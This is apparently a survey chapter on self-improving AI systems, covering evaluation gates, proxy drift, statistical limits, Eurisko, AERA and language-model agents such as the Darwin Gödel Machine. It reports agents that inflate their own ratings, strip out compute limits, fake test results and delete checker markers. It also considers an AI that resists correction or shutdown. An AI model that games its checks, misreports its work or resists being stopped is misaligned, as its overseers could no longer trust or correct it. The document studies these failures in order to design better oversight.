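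Theorem 3 adds three limits. The gate runs each program for at most T steps, evaluates at most B candidates, and allows the proposer at most T_E steps to write each one. A proxy score replaces the true score. It is 1 if the program prints 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise.

The gate can now check every candidate within a fixed number of steps. It first runs the current program for up to T steps. It then gives the proposer up to T_E steps to produce each of B candidates, skips any that aren't finished in time, and runs each of the others for up to T steps. It returns the first candidate with a higher proxy score than the current program, or reports that there is none. If T and T_E are both a million and B is 100, this takes at most 201 million simulated steps. Any candidate the gate returns is an improvement on the proxy score, and the gate always finds one if any of the 100 candidates qualifies.

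The self-referential candidate q fails because it runs out of time. To compute the gate's decision, q has to run the gate, which simulates programs for up to T steps each. This takes more than T steps in total, so q cannot print anything before the limit. Its proxy score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it on that score. Without the limit, q would eventually compute that the gate had rejected it and print 1. The gate has therefore rejected a true improvement, but this does not contradict Theorem 3, which covers only the proxy score.

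The gate may calculate a different limit for each program, as long as it fixes that limit before the test starts. The contradiction returns only if the score depends on behaviour beyond every limit that the gate sets in advance.

In principle, limited memory also removes the contradiction. A deterministic program confined to one kilobyte can be in only 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466, so within that many steps it either stops or starts to repeat itself. A gate with more memory could run the program until one of these happens. No real gate could run it that long, so the gate's designers would still have to set a much shorter limit and accept a proxy.

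Agents that act in an environment are harder to test, because the gate must average over everything the environment might do. Moser and colleagues show that the gate can calculate this average exactly under some further conditions: the agent has finitely many actions, observations and steps, each decision has a time limit, and the probabilities and rewards are known fractions. But with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10^20 histories to check, so a gate for a real agent has to test a sample of them instead.

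### Proxy drift

A gate can make no errors in judging its proxy score in any round and still make the system worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example, shown here with ten tasks and a time limit for each. The true score is the number of tasks the system solves, however long it takes, and the proxy score is the number it solves within the limit.

The first program solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each. Each update speeds up one of the slow solutions but leaves the program unable to solve another task.

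| Accepted updates | Solved within the limit (proxy score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Over five rounds the proxy score rises from 0 to 5, while the true score falls from 10 to 5. The gate judges every change correctly by the proxy score, and none of the programs tries to deceive it. This decline also differs from the one Tětek and colleagues studied, which results from small errors the agent makes when choosing its successor.

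The true score in this example cannot keep falling. A task solved within the limit also counts towards the true score, so the true score cannot be lower than the proxy score. After the fifth update both are 5, and any further update that the gate accepts must raise the proxy score, and therefore the true score, to at least 6. Many real proxies, such as the email program's score on old messages, do not limit how far the true score can fall in this way.

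Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short time limit for most rounds and occasionally testing with a longer one. In the example, a slightly longer limit would reveal the slow solutions and show how many had disappeared. They do not establish how fast a system could drift if its proposer learned when the longer tests took place.

A separate measure can also expose a misleading proxy in practice. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that automated the later stages of training a language model with 30 billion parameters. In later rounds, it found changes that pushed its internal metric to record highs while an external score stalled between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then stopped treating internal gains as sufficient evidence and looked for changes that might lower the internal metric but raise the external score. It could do this only because it had access to the external score.

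### How much a finite sample can guarantee

In the ten-task example, the gate tests every task that counts. Most gates test only a sample, such as the email program's 1,000 saved messages, and a candidate may do well on it by luck. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines which guarantees from finite data still hold when a learner can rewrite itself.

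The answer depends on capacity, which is how flexible a family of rules is. Capacity is measured here by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose each email has a suspicion score, and a rule blocks every email at or above some threshold. A single email can get either label, depending on the threshold. But no threshold blocks an email that scores 3 and lets through one that scores 7. Every pair of emails has a similar limit, so the VC dimension is 1.

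More flexible rules have a higher capacity. A rule might block an email when some polynomial of its suspicion score is positive. If the polynomial can have any degree up to d, the capacity is d + 1. Polynomials of degree 999 can therefore fit any labels, even random ones, on 1,000 messages with different scores, so a perfect result on those messages would be no evidence of how well the rule will work on future mail.

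The paper relies on a standard bound. For a family with capacity K and n random examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every rule's measured error rate is within ε of its true error rate, where

ε = c × √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

and c is a constant. Take c = 1 for illustration, and δ = 0.05. With K = 10 and 1,000 examples, ε is about 0.114, or 11.4 percentage points. With 100,000 examples it falls to 1.1 points. With K = 1,000 and only 1,000 examples it is about 100 points, which is no guarantee at all.

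Wang and colleagues study the guarantee that a learner, given enough examples, will probably find a rule almost as good as the best one available to it, whatever process generates the data. They prove that self-modification preserves this guarantee if and only if the rules available to all reachable successors, taken together, have finite capacity. Otherwise, for any number of examples, the system could reach a set of rules too flexible for it to choose well among them from that many examples.

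Capping each successor's capacity separately is not enough. A successor with one built-in rule has a capacity of 0, because it cannot give any message both labels. But a system that may install any such successor can choose from every possible rule, so the combined capacity is unlimited.

A fixed memory always caps capacity. Programs of at most b bits have a combined capacity of at most b, because there are too few of them to label more than b examples in every possible way. Every physical machine therefore has a cap, but it may be too high to be useful. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so with c = 1 the bound would require about 80 billion examples to estimate error rates to within one percentage point.

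Limited memory can also make learning impossible. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that has to find an unknown threshold among the whole numbers, a task with a capacity of only 1. If its memory has 1,000 possible states, it can end up with at most 1,000 different rules. Suppose it cannot store the true threshold, and the examples are split evenly between the numbers just below and just above that threshold. The learner will get about half of them wrong, however many it sees. A memory limit therefore guarantees good learning only relative to the rules the memory can hold.

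### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a gate with two conditions. First, the candidate must belong to a family of rules with a capacity of at most K, which the designers choose in advance. Second, its error rate on a separate validation sample must be lower than the current system's by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest true improvement the designers want to accept.

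The margin works because each measured error rate is off by at most ε. The new system's true error rate is at most its measured rate plus ε. Its measured rate is at most the old measured rate minus 2ε + τ, and the old measured rate is at most the old true rate plus ε. Adding these together gives

new true error ≤ old true error − τ.

Suppose a spam filter gets 5 percent of messages wrong, and the designers choose K = 10 and τ = 0.01. With 1,000 validation messages, a candidate must lower the error rate by 23.8 points, which is impossible. With 100,000 messages the required drop is 3.3 points, so the gate would accept a candidate with a measured error rate of 1.7 percent but not one with 2 percent. A gate strict enough to guarantee improvement therefore also rejects many candidates that are real improvements.

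The gate can use the same validation messages for any number of candidates, because the bound covers the whole family. The designers must choose the family and the margins before they see those messages. The gate's acceptance rule also limits how many changes the system can make. If the filter starts with a true error rate of 5 percent and no rule in the family has a rate below 1 percent, the gate can accept at most four changes that each lower the rate by a full percentage point.

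Designers can raise the cap, K, as data accumulates. Wang and colleagues suggest making K proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so a hundred times as much data would allow ten times the capacity. The system can then keep improving, but only as fast as new data arrives. The guarantee also requires that the system either cannot rewrite the gate or keeps the same cap in every rewrite.

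An early version of the paper included a small simulation of a classifier that could keep raising the degree of its polynomial. It had 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, with 35 percent of the labels flipped at random. The classifier ended up with a test error of 0.409 when it accepted any increase in degree that did not raise its training error, compared with 0.350 under the Two-Gate rule. This is weak evidence for capacity caps, because the uncapped classifier did not use a validation test either. The cap may also have had no effect, because it was 31 and the polynomials stopped at degree 30, which in one variable gives a capacity of exactly 31.

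In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same researchers examined whether too much optimisation makes a system harder to correct (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They capped the total amount of training instead of the capacity. A classifier that trained past the cap was almost as accurate as one that stopped (91.5 percent compared with 91.7), but the gap between its test loss and its training loss was 0.058 instead of 0.030. When the researchers then gave both classifiers the same small batch of corrections, accuracy on other correction examples rose by 0.44 percentage points in the overtrained classifier and by 0.50 in the other.

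A gate that measured only accuracy would have missed any such loss of responsiveness. But the reported uncertainties are larger than both the difference in the gaps and the difference in the gains. Wang and colleagues present the experiment only as a toy illustration.

A well-known objection to capacity bounds is that modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and still predict well, although such bounds guarantee almost nothing about them. Wang and colleagues reply that one such network may be fine, but that the risk builds up over hundreds of self-made changes. That is plausible, but the theorem shows only that the guarantee disappears above the cap, and performance may still be good. A gate can also test a finished candidate on examples that played no part in its design, as Wu and colleagues do. The candidate's capacity then doesn't matter, but every test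 needs new data.

### What happens in ordinary improvement loops

The impossibility theorems establish that each gate has a candidate it misjudges, but not how often a real proposer would produce one. Moser and colleagues stress that useful gates remain possible in restricted settings. Almost every practical gate has a time limit and a finite number of candidates, so Theorem 3 and proxy drift describe it better than Theorem 1. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) proposes a measure suited to ordinary practice. It takes the changes that a system actually proposes and its evaluator scores as gains, and measures the proportion that make the system worse in use. In the ten-task example, this proportion is 100 percent.

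The most basic problem in many real self-modification loops is chance. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model received examples of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instructions. The loop adopted the highest-scoring version if it beat the current one on a small test set, which was the same in every round. They measured real progress on 600 other items.

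The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites did, depending on the setting. The best of four measured scores is also likely to be inflated by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The loop's final score exceeded its accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Chance alone can make a system worse over many rounds of testing. Hu and Tang describe a case in which all candidate changes are slightly and equally harmful, and the gate draws a fresh test set each round. Suppose every candidate is one point worse than the current system, and one passes by chance in 30 percent of rounds. Performance then falls by an average of 0.3 points a round, or 30 points in 100 rounds, although every accepted change showed a gain on its test set.

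In practice, some early exploratory runs got worse in this way, but the effect did not reappear in a larger preregistered study. Two more cautious acceptance rules also did no better over whole runs than accepting any higher score. One possible reason is that later candidates have to beat a lucky score on the same test items, which provides a safety margin but may also block real improvements. Designers can remove the average exaggeration by checking the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

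Reusing a test set also leaks information about it to the proposer, as happens with a hidden gate. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a gate called REUSE that allows for this. The proposer sees no scores and learns only which candidate, if any, the gate accepted, so later candidates can depend on the test set only through the history of decisions. The gate divides its permitted chance of error among all the histories that could have occurred. With eight candidates a round and five changes accepted so far, there are about 2.3 trillion possible histories by round 100.

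This division bounds the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run, but later changes need stronger evidence. Suppose the permitted chance is 5 percent, the test set has 10,000 tasks, and the candidate and the current system get different results on a tenth of them. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the gate can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the improvement has to be about 3.1 points for the gate to detect it reliably.

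Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest land, with a language model proposing changes for 200 rounds. Up to 20.7 percent of the changes accepted by other gates were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives, so the stricter gate sacrificed almost no performance on this task. The guarantee holds only if the test tasks are a random sample of the work the system will do and are scored in the way that matters to its users. If the tests had a time limit that users did not care about, REUSE could still approve every step in the ten-task example.

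## Systems that change themselves in small steps within fixed limits

REUSE and similar gates test a change before the system adopts it. A system can also adopt a small change immediately, watch the results and undo the change if they are poor. This takes little computation beforehand, and the evidence comes from real work instead of a saved test set. However, a bad change can do harm before the system removes it. Researchers built several such systems before language models could write programs. All of them keep some part fixed, though the earliest gained this protection only after one of its rules began to inflate its own rating.

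### Eurisko's rules and their ratings

In *EURISKO* (1983), Douglas Lenat described a program that looked for new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding concepts. One heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko stored every concept and heuristic as a record with many named slots. One slot, Worth, held a rating from 0 to 1,000 that helped the program choose between rules. Heuristics had the same format as other concepts, so they could modify one another.

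At first, Eurisko's changes to its own heuristics were almost always useless. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and a random edit to a large block usually breaks it. Lenat gradually divided the blocks among dozens of slots, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Each slot had a known purpose and format, so Eurisko could change one piece and often get a working rule. But its attempts to rewrite its control code, the loop that selects tasks and rules, always caused bugs.

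Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat checked the program's work after about every 12 hours of running, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He claimed about 60 percent of the credit for the wins. Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes. In one case, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit.

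The program's own rating system also had loopholes. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how the records of who had created each concept all named Lenat at first, but more and more named the heuristic responsible as a run went on. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, a nearly perfect proxy score, although it had discovered nothing. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

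This was hard to prevent, because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards written into it. Lenat finally added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

It is also hard to decide how much to protect. While studying functions of Lisp, the programming language it was written in, Eurisko found a way to overwrite some of Lisp's basic symbols and damaged the environment it was running in. It also created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The problem ended because Eurisko happened to delete that heuristic among the first.

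### Undoing changes that did not speed up reward

Eurisko depended on a person to notice bad ratings. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) replaced the person with an automatic check. The paper's learner chooses its next instruction using a table of probabilities, called its policy. Before it changes the policy, it saves the old values on a stack, a list where the newest entry always comes off first.

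From time to time, the success-story algorithm checks the most recent change still in force. It compares the average reward per step since that change with the average since the previous change, or since the start if there was none. If the first average is not higher, the algorithm undoes the change by restoring the saved values, then checks the previous change.

Suppose a learner has earned a total reward of 40 by time 100. It made one change at time 60, when the total was 18, and another at time 80, when the total was 30. Since time 80 it has earned 10 in 20 steps, or 0.50 a step. Since time 60 it has earned 22 in 40 steps, or 0.55 a step. The algorithm undoes the later change because 0.50 is less than 0.55. It then compares 0.55 with the lifetime average of 40/100 = 0.40 and keeps the earlier change. The later change would have been kept if the algorithm had compared it only with the lifetime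 average, even though the learner had earned more, 0.60 a step, between times 60 and 80.

If R(t) is the total reward at time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of the surviving changes, then after each check

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

The check counts the time the learner spends computing, which suits a system with limited computing power. A slow method of learning lowers the average reward unless it brings enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. An early change also gets credit for any reward that later changes bring, so the check can favour a change whose only benefit is making the learner better at finding further changes, as recursive self-improvement requires. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber's earlier report on this approach, describes it as limited in principle only by the finite hardware.

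Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the check on a learner that had to find increasingly distant goals in a maze. When each version used its best learning rate, the learner took 873,000 steps in total with the check and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 policy changes were still in force with the check, compared with 996 without it. In a related version of the experiment, the learner was too specialised after finding the fifth goal. Rewards then slowed, so the algorithm undid some of the specialisation, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner.

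In another experiment, the policy could choose the instruction that altered it, so the learner could change how often it modified itself. It had to calculate a series of formulas that ended with (x + y − z)⁸. It soon began to modify itself much more often, then less often once there was little left to learn. It kept only about 200 of about 500,000 modifications. The learner took about 10⁸ trials, and Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ for the last formula alone. That comparison overstates the method's advantage because the learner could practise on easier formulas first, so the maze result is better evidence for the check itself.

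The algorithm has only one history to learn from, so it cannot determine why the reward changed. For example, a spam filter that earns a point for every message it sorts correctly may undo a good rule because little mail arrived in August, or keep a useless one because more arrived in September. Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that the method makes little sense where rewards keep falling whatever the learner does. Undoing a change also restores only the policy, so if a bad rule has deleted a customer's mail, undoing the rule does not recover it.

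The learner can also influence when the check takes place, using an instruction that ends a series of changes and sets how many more rewards must arrive before the next check. This gives slow improvements time to take effect, but a harmful change can also delay the check that would remove it. The learner cannot control the comparison or the stack of saved values.

### How AERA adds and removes models

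AERA, an architecture by Nivel and colleagues, also tries changes and removes those that fail, but it evaluates each small piece of knowledge separately. Its seed contains a few basic commands, some drives and hand-written top-level models. A drive is a permanent goal or constraint set by the programmer, such as "keep operating successfully". The system cannot directly observe whether it has satisfied a drive like this, so a top-level model links the drive to something it can observe, such as a reward from its owner.

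A model connects two patterns, for example "a hand holding a cube moves" and "the cube moves". When the system observes the first pattern, the model predicts the second. When the second is a goal, the model makes the first a subgoal. The system therefore uses the same model for both prediction and planning. A skill consists of many models that feed into one another.

AERA creates new models when a prediction fails or when it achieves a goal unexpectedly. It searches its recent inputs for something that came before the surprise and guesses that this was the cause. Many such guesses are wrong, so a monitor checks every prediction and updates the model's reliability, which is

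correct predictions / (all predictions + 1).

A model with one correct prediction out of one has a reliability of 0.5, and a model with nine out of nine has 0.9. A new model therefore needs a record of correct predictions before it gains much influence.

AERA uses two reliability thresholds, say 0.4 and 0.2, to handle poor models. A model whose reliability falls below 0.4 makes only silent predictions, which other models cannot use. The monitors still check these predictions, so the model can return to service if it improves. If its reliability falls below 0.2, AERA deletes it. A long record of past predictions would delay silencing. A model with 900 correct predictions out of 1,000 would need more than 1,250 failures in a row to fall below 0.4, even if a change in the world had made it useless. AERA therefore scales the record down to a fixed number of cases when it decides whether to silence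 a model.

To illustrate how models become more general, Nivel and colleagues describe a system whose goal is to catch a bus to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses on line 19, with different licence plates, both go there. The system adds a version of its rule that ignores the plate. If this version predicts well, it replaces the versions tied to particular plates. It also has fewer details to check, which frees some computing power for other work.

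AERA uses small models for much the same reason that Lenat divided up his heuristics, since replacing a small piece disturbs the rest of the system less. But thousands of models together determine what the system does, and the monitors score each one only on its own predictions, so a set of individually accurate models can still lead to a plan that nobody wanted.

Nivel and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement. The name is partly justified, because better models direct AERA's attention to more useful inputs, which helps it learn the next models. However, the procedure for writing and testing models is part of a fixed program called the executive, so AERA can get better at applying this procedure but cannot invent a better one.

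### Sharing out scarce processor time

AERA never has time to apply every model to every input. Each such combination is a job, and a scheduler runs the jobs with the highest priority first. Priority depends partly on urgency, which is

1 − (time left for this input) / (longest time left for any input + U),

where U is a positive constant. The expected value of an ordinary input is its urgency multiplied by its likelihood. The scheduler multiplies this by the model's utility, which depends on how valuable the goals are that the model currently serves.

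Suppose the most distant deadline is 8 seconds away and U is 2 seconds. A prediction about an event due in 2 seconds has an urgency of 0.8, and one about an event due in 8 seconds has an urgency of 0.2. If the first event is 50 percent likely and the second 90 percent, their expected values are 0.40 and 0.18. If the models are equally useful, the scheduler handles the nearer event first, even though that event is less likely. The scheduler recalculates priorities as deadlines approach and goals change.

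When AERA has too much to do, low-priority jobs wait and may never run, so it considers fewer possibilities but keeps working. Engineers call this graceful degradation. AERA can also ignore unlikely predictions, which shortens its chains of reasoning because likelihood falls as a chain grows. A chain of three models, each with a reliability of 0.9, gives a likelihood of 0.73, and a chain of ten gives 0.35. AERA can also save time by retiring more models, deleting those it has not used recently, and lowering the priority of some drives.

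Lowering a drive's priority is a problem for control because a drive can be a constraint. AERA cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, but a constraint with a very low priority may have little effect even if its text never changes. If AERA predicts that a plan will make another goal fail, it cancels the plan only if the other goal has a higher expected value. It can therefore violate a constraint to complete a more valuable task. It may also violate one because it lacks the time to predict the violation.

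Engineers avoid this problem in conventional control software for machinery by proving beforehand that every required job will run on time. They cannot prove this for AERA, because it creates its jobs as it learns, and Nivel and colleagues restrict it to missions that do not require strictly predictable behaviour. If a constraint must always hold, designers would have to enforce it outside the scheduler, for example with a device that limits how far a robot arm can move.

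### What the prototype learned

Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype, S1, by letting it watch two people talk in a virtual room. Motion sensors recorded their head and arm movements, and speech recognition turned their words into text. S1 then took the place of one person and continued the conversation with the other.

In the first experiment, an interviewer asked a second person to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them in certain places. S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns, and afterwards played either role without error. It learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture and "it" with an object mentioned earlier. It also learned that it could get an object moved by asking someone else to do it. The seed already specified how S1's basic commands affected hands and objects.

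The second experiment was an interview about recycling. The vocabulary had 100 words, and S1 received no grammar. It watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues again report no errors afterwards in word order or in the timing of speech and gestures. S1 also learned to interrupt to keep the interview within its time limit.

These were impressive results for a system that learned while it ran, but the tests were narrow. The human participants were two of the developers, who knew what S1 was supposed to learn, and S1 was later tested with one of the people it had watched. The team also let S1 keep watching until it accurately predicted all the main types of event, which made later errors less likely. In the second experiment, the speech recogniser could output only the 100 permitted words. Language models now routinely deal with strangers who speak freely, but these experiments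 do not show how S1 would perform with one.

They also show little about control. S1 counted as "pleasing the interviewer" when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question. This is a proxy score, and protecting it from rewriting does not make it more accurate. Nivel and colleagues had also implemented a function that lets AERA record and model its own workload to manage its resources, but they did not use it in the demonstration. S1 is therefore evidence that a small seed can grow useful models, but not that the system can safely decide what to give up when computing power runs short.

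### Teaching a system as it grows

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* treats AERA as a proof of concept for a broader class of systems called experience-based AI. Summarising the approach in a 2017 workshop talk, Steunebrink said that changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. An additive change adds a new piece without overwriting the old ones, so removing it restores the earlier behaviour. The system doesn't have to reason about a change before making it, and Steunebrink describes the accumulated evidence as a backward-looking "proof" of improvement.

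This kind of evidence works best for predictions, because a silent model can make a thousand wrong ones without affecting anything. A system cannot test a dangerous action this way. It has to simulate the action with its existing models, which may be wrong in the new situation where they are needed. AERA's reliability measure also counts all errors equally. A model that is right 999 times out of 1,000 has a reliability of 0.998 and stays in use, whether its one error misplaced a cube or injured someone.

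Steunebrink proposes supervising the system closely while it is still weak. Davey reports that Steunebrink was developing a syllabus of what to teach and in what order, with tests after each stage. Teachers would use the results to decide whether to continue, repeat the lesson or start over. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* gives a reason for preferring this to proofs. A system might perfectly optimise its initial utility function, but that function could be wrong, and human designers are not wise enough to rule this out. A long period of teaching gives people more chances to discover such a mistake.

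However, classroom tests may predict behaviour elsewhere no better than the proofs that Steunebrink distrusted. Teaching is also slow, since S1 needed 20 hours of examples for a single kind of interview. The conference paper describes built-in drives that the system cannot delete, but notes that careful programming cannot stop a system from altering its own hardware to get around them. The paper's proposed tests are therefore meant to measure whether the system understands and has come to value its constraints.

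### Bounded, but not under orders

Although AERA has fixed bounds, its operators cannot count on it to follow orders. Nivel and colleagues define autonomy as freedom from outside interference, including by the designers, and want the system to run for long periods without them. AERA handles an instruction like any other input, so the instruction's effect depends on which models respond to it and how much processor time the scheduler gives them. An overloaded system might postpone or ignore an order to stop.

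Eurisko worked in a similar way. Lenat wrote that its user "can request but never demand". A request to change a concept joined the program's task list with very high priority, but another task could still come first. The program responded quickly to interruptions only because some of its rules called for courtesy. This mattered little in practice because Lenat could stop the machine and edit its rules every morning, but designers can't do that with a system that works far from them for months.

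A good argument for indirect instruction is that an operator may not know what the system has learned since the last contact, so an order that made sense yesterday may now be dangerous. A delivery robot that knows a bridge has closed should not obey an old instruction to cross it. But this argument assumes that the system's goals are right. The ban on rewriting motivations also protects bad drives, so AERA could resist correction much as the realistic chess agent would. A system with a drive to "keep operating successfully" even has a reason to avoid being switched off, once it has learned what the switch does.

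Later work by two of AERA's designers gives instructions a more central place. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe general intelligence as "work on command". They reject both the idea that language models are about to produce it and the idea that it cannot exist. A system that obeys instructions in ordinary work might still not accept changes to its goals.

Designers could reduce the conflict by building a stop command into AERA's executive, which learned models cannot rewrite. The command would then take effect without competing for processor time, and the system could still evaluate all other instructions itself. The system would still need a drive that gave it no reason to prevent people from using the command.

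## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

Lenat found that random edits usually broke Eurisko's rules, and AERA could learn only small models in a fixed format. A language model is much better at proposing changes because it can read a whole program, suggest why the program failed and write a plausible repair. Since 2023, researchers have used this ability to build agents that edit their own scaffolds. In most of these agents the model's weights stay frozen, so the agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow but always calls the same model.

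### Two early systems

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is code, it can take itself as input. Its score is then the average score of the solutions it produces for a set of ordinary tasks.

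In the main task, a program must label strings of ten bits by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. It gets example strings with labels, a few of them wrong, and has to label new strings correctly. Average performance on new instances rose over the rounds when GPT-4 wrote the changes, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver that GPT-4 had produced in four rounds also beat the original on five other tasks, including one kind of logic puzzle, where it raised the score from 21.2 to 75.1 percent.

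Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the computing limits into the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them. They then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver does not edit.

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that edits its own code while the code is running, including the part that decides what to edit. Using GPT-3.5 and at most 30 rounds, the agent scored 64.2 percent on a test of multilingual mathematics, compared with 28.0 percent for the standard step-by-step prompt it started with and 53.4 percent for an automated agent designer with a fixed procedure. But the process was unstable. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 runs on this test, and 14 runs ended with a worse agent than they started with. Another four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its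 own improvement procedure.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of working agents so that if one agent damages itself, the search can continue from another.

The first agent in the archive had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. A round on SWE-bench has five steps:

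1. The search program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It then describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts 10 tasks, which check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. The strongest children then attempt another 140.
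5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves 30 percent and has none gets 0.119, so the search is slightly more likely to try the weaker but unexplored agent.

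A child that scores lower than its parent still passes this gate and joins the archive, and its score only affects its chance of having children. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because a change that lowers the score at first can make a later improvement possible. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents. The gate still rejected many agents, since only 51.3 percent of the new ones could edit code.

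The run lasted 80 rounds, took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing all 80 agents this way would have cost $28,000, more than the whole run.

### How much of the gain was recursive

The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on a sample of Polyglot tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature changed.

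| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample | Cost of SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | $22,000 |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | $10,000 |
| No archive, always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | $10,000 |
| Always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |

When the first agent makes every edit, the editor never improves, so there is no recursion. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained by the full system on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so most of the improvement came from repeated editing and selection. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence of recursion, because the better coding agents seem to have made better edits to themselves.

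That evidence is limited because the full system cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor, though both ran for the same number of rounds. The fixed-editor version made most of its progress early and then slowed, so extra money might not have helped it much. Chance is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

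The headline scores also somewhat overstate the final agents' ability, because the search picks the best of many agents using the same tasks that produce the scores. This is the winner's curse that Hu and Tang measured. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2 percent, about the same as on the sample, but the best evolved agent scored 30.7 percent, down from 38.0 percent on the sample.

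The changes were ordinary software engineering. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

### The agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in its own agents. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output, without running anything. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

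To detect this, the team's code wrote special markers into the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the model only imitated the log, it would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program would find them. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding this imitation and up to one more for using real tools in every call to the model. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

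One agent removed the code that wrote the markers and reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checker found nothing even though the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without evading the checker, partly by deleting invented tool results from its output.

Hiding the checker helped, since agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the checker relied on a log that the agents' own code produced, so an agent could defeat it without knowing how it worked. Designers therefore have to protect both the checker and the records it uses. Here, a program outside the agent should have observed each tool call directly and written the markers in the log.

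The main experiment had a similar risk, because the model that suggested improvements could read the hidden tests for failed tasks and might have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign that it had.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on programming tasks, and it depends on the fact that rewriting an agent is also programming, so agents that score higher tend to be better at rewriting agents. This would not hold for a task such as reviewing research papers, because an agent that learns to review papers doesn't become better at editing code. The system's instructions for finding improvements are also fixed and written for programming tasks.

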